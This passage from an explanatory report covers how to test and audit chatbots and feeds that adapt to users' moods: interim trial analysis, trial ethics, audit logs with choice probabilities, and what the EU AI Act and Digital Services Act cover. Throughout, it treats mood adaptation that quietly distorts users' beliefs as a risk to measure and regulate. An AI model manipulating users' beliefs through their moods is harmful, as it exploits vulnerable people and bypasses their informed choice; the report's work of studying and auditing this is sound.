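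Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers test the data at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the risk rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team avoided this by not analysing any results until the final survey. But in a trial that might harm people, somebody has to look earlier. An independent committee could review the data, using a very strict threshold for significance at first and a looser one later. In a common version of this scheme, a trial with five reviews needs only about 3 per cent more people than a trial with one.

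### Ethics of the trial

The trial deliberately exposes people to a system that may distort their beliefs, so it is easier to justify if the company already uses mood adaptation. The mood-blind and shuffled arms then remove or disrupt adaptation that participants would otherwise get. A company should not build a more manipulative system just to measure the harm.

Facebook's contagion experiment relied on general terms of use for consent, while the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had approval from an ethics committee at Berkeley and informed consent from every participant. In the three-arm trial, the consent form should state that the system estimates moods and that some versions act on them. That warning could make people more careful and so reduce the effect, but all three arms would receive it, so the comparison would remain fair.

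Every version should respond to signs of suicide risk in the same way, whatever mood estimate it is using. The independent committee should also have the power to stop one arm. Afterwards, participants should learn which version they had and see accurate information on the beliefs the trial measured.

### What an auditor needs to see

An audit of mood adaptation requires more than a list of posts or messages. For each decision, the logs should record:

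- the time, the content the user saw and the alternatives the system considered
- the signals it received and any mood estimate it made
- the version of the model, the user's stored memory and any experiment the user was part of
- the reward the developers were training for, and how the user reacted
- the probability with which the system chose that content.

Wei and colleagues call for audit trails in systems that sense the body. An auditor needs the raw signals even if the system never estimates a mood. These signals are sensitive, so they require strict limits on who can see them.

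The recorded probabilities let an auditor estimate how people would have reacted to a different policy. Suppose the live feed showed a clip with a probability of 0.2, and a mood-blind feed would have shown it with a probability of 0.1. The auditor then counts the user's reaction to that clip at half weight. This works well for immediate reactions, but over months the weights multiply. If the mood-blind probability were 1.1 times the live one every day for 90 days, one user's record would have a weight of about 5,300. A few such users would determine the result, so logs cannot replace a long trial.

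### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and require an assessment of each case. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. A system falls under it only if it impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

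A slow change in belief fits this rule poorly. The rule would probably not cover someone who has become more pessimistic about the economy but has not yet decided anything differently. A separate ban covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Unemployment might count as such a situation, but a low mood alone is not listed.

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't cover chatbots that read text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and bans such systems only in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that, under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the ban doesn't apply to inferring emotions from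 written text. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines do cover inferring emotions from the way an employee types.

The chatbot that used heart rate and pupil size would therefore probably count as an emotion recognition system, while one that judges mood from a typed message would not. PAIR is a harder case because it records speech but converts it to text before estimating mood. Scrolling speed is also unclear, since it is more like typing rhythm than text. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside the bans can still break other laws, including the EU's data protection law.

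The European Union's AI Act allows emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools but classes it as high-risk. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, which would help auditors. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Even then, they will not apply to a chatbot merely because it reads moods from text.

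### Who can compel access

The same amendment strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain how they work, and keep the data needed to check compliance. It can also inspect companies' offices, appoint outside auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. National authorities generally remain responsible for a companion app that runs on another company's model.

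The office can use these powers, and the information it collects with them, only to enforce the AI Act. If a chatbot's text-based mood adaptation breaks none of the Act's rules, the office may have little reason to ask for the chatbot's logs.

The amendment makes the Digital Services Act (DSA) the starting point for large platforms. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to public debate and mental well-being, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their legal duties, so a platform could pass without anyone having measured its users' beliefs.

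Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators access to the data they need to check compliance. It also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, and a detailed procedure for these requests has applied since October 2025. A researcher could use it to ask for records of what a feed showed people on their bad evenings. But Article 40 does not let researchers make a platform run an experiment. Article 35 mentions testing recommender systems as one way to reduce risks, so the Commission could press a platform to run the three-arm trial, but the law does not specifically require one.
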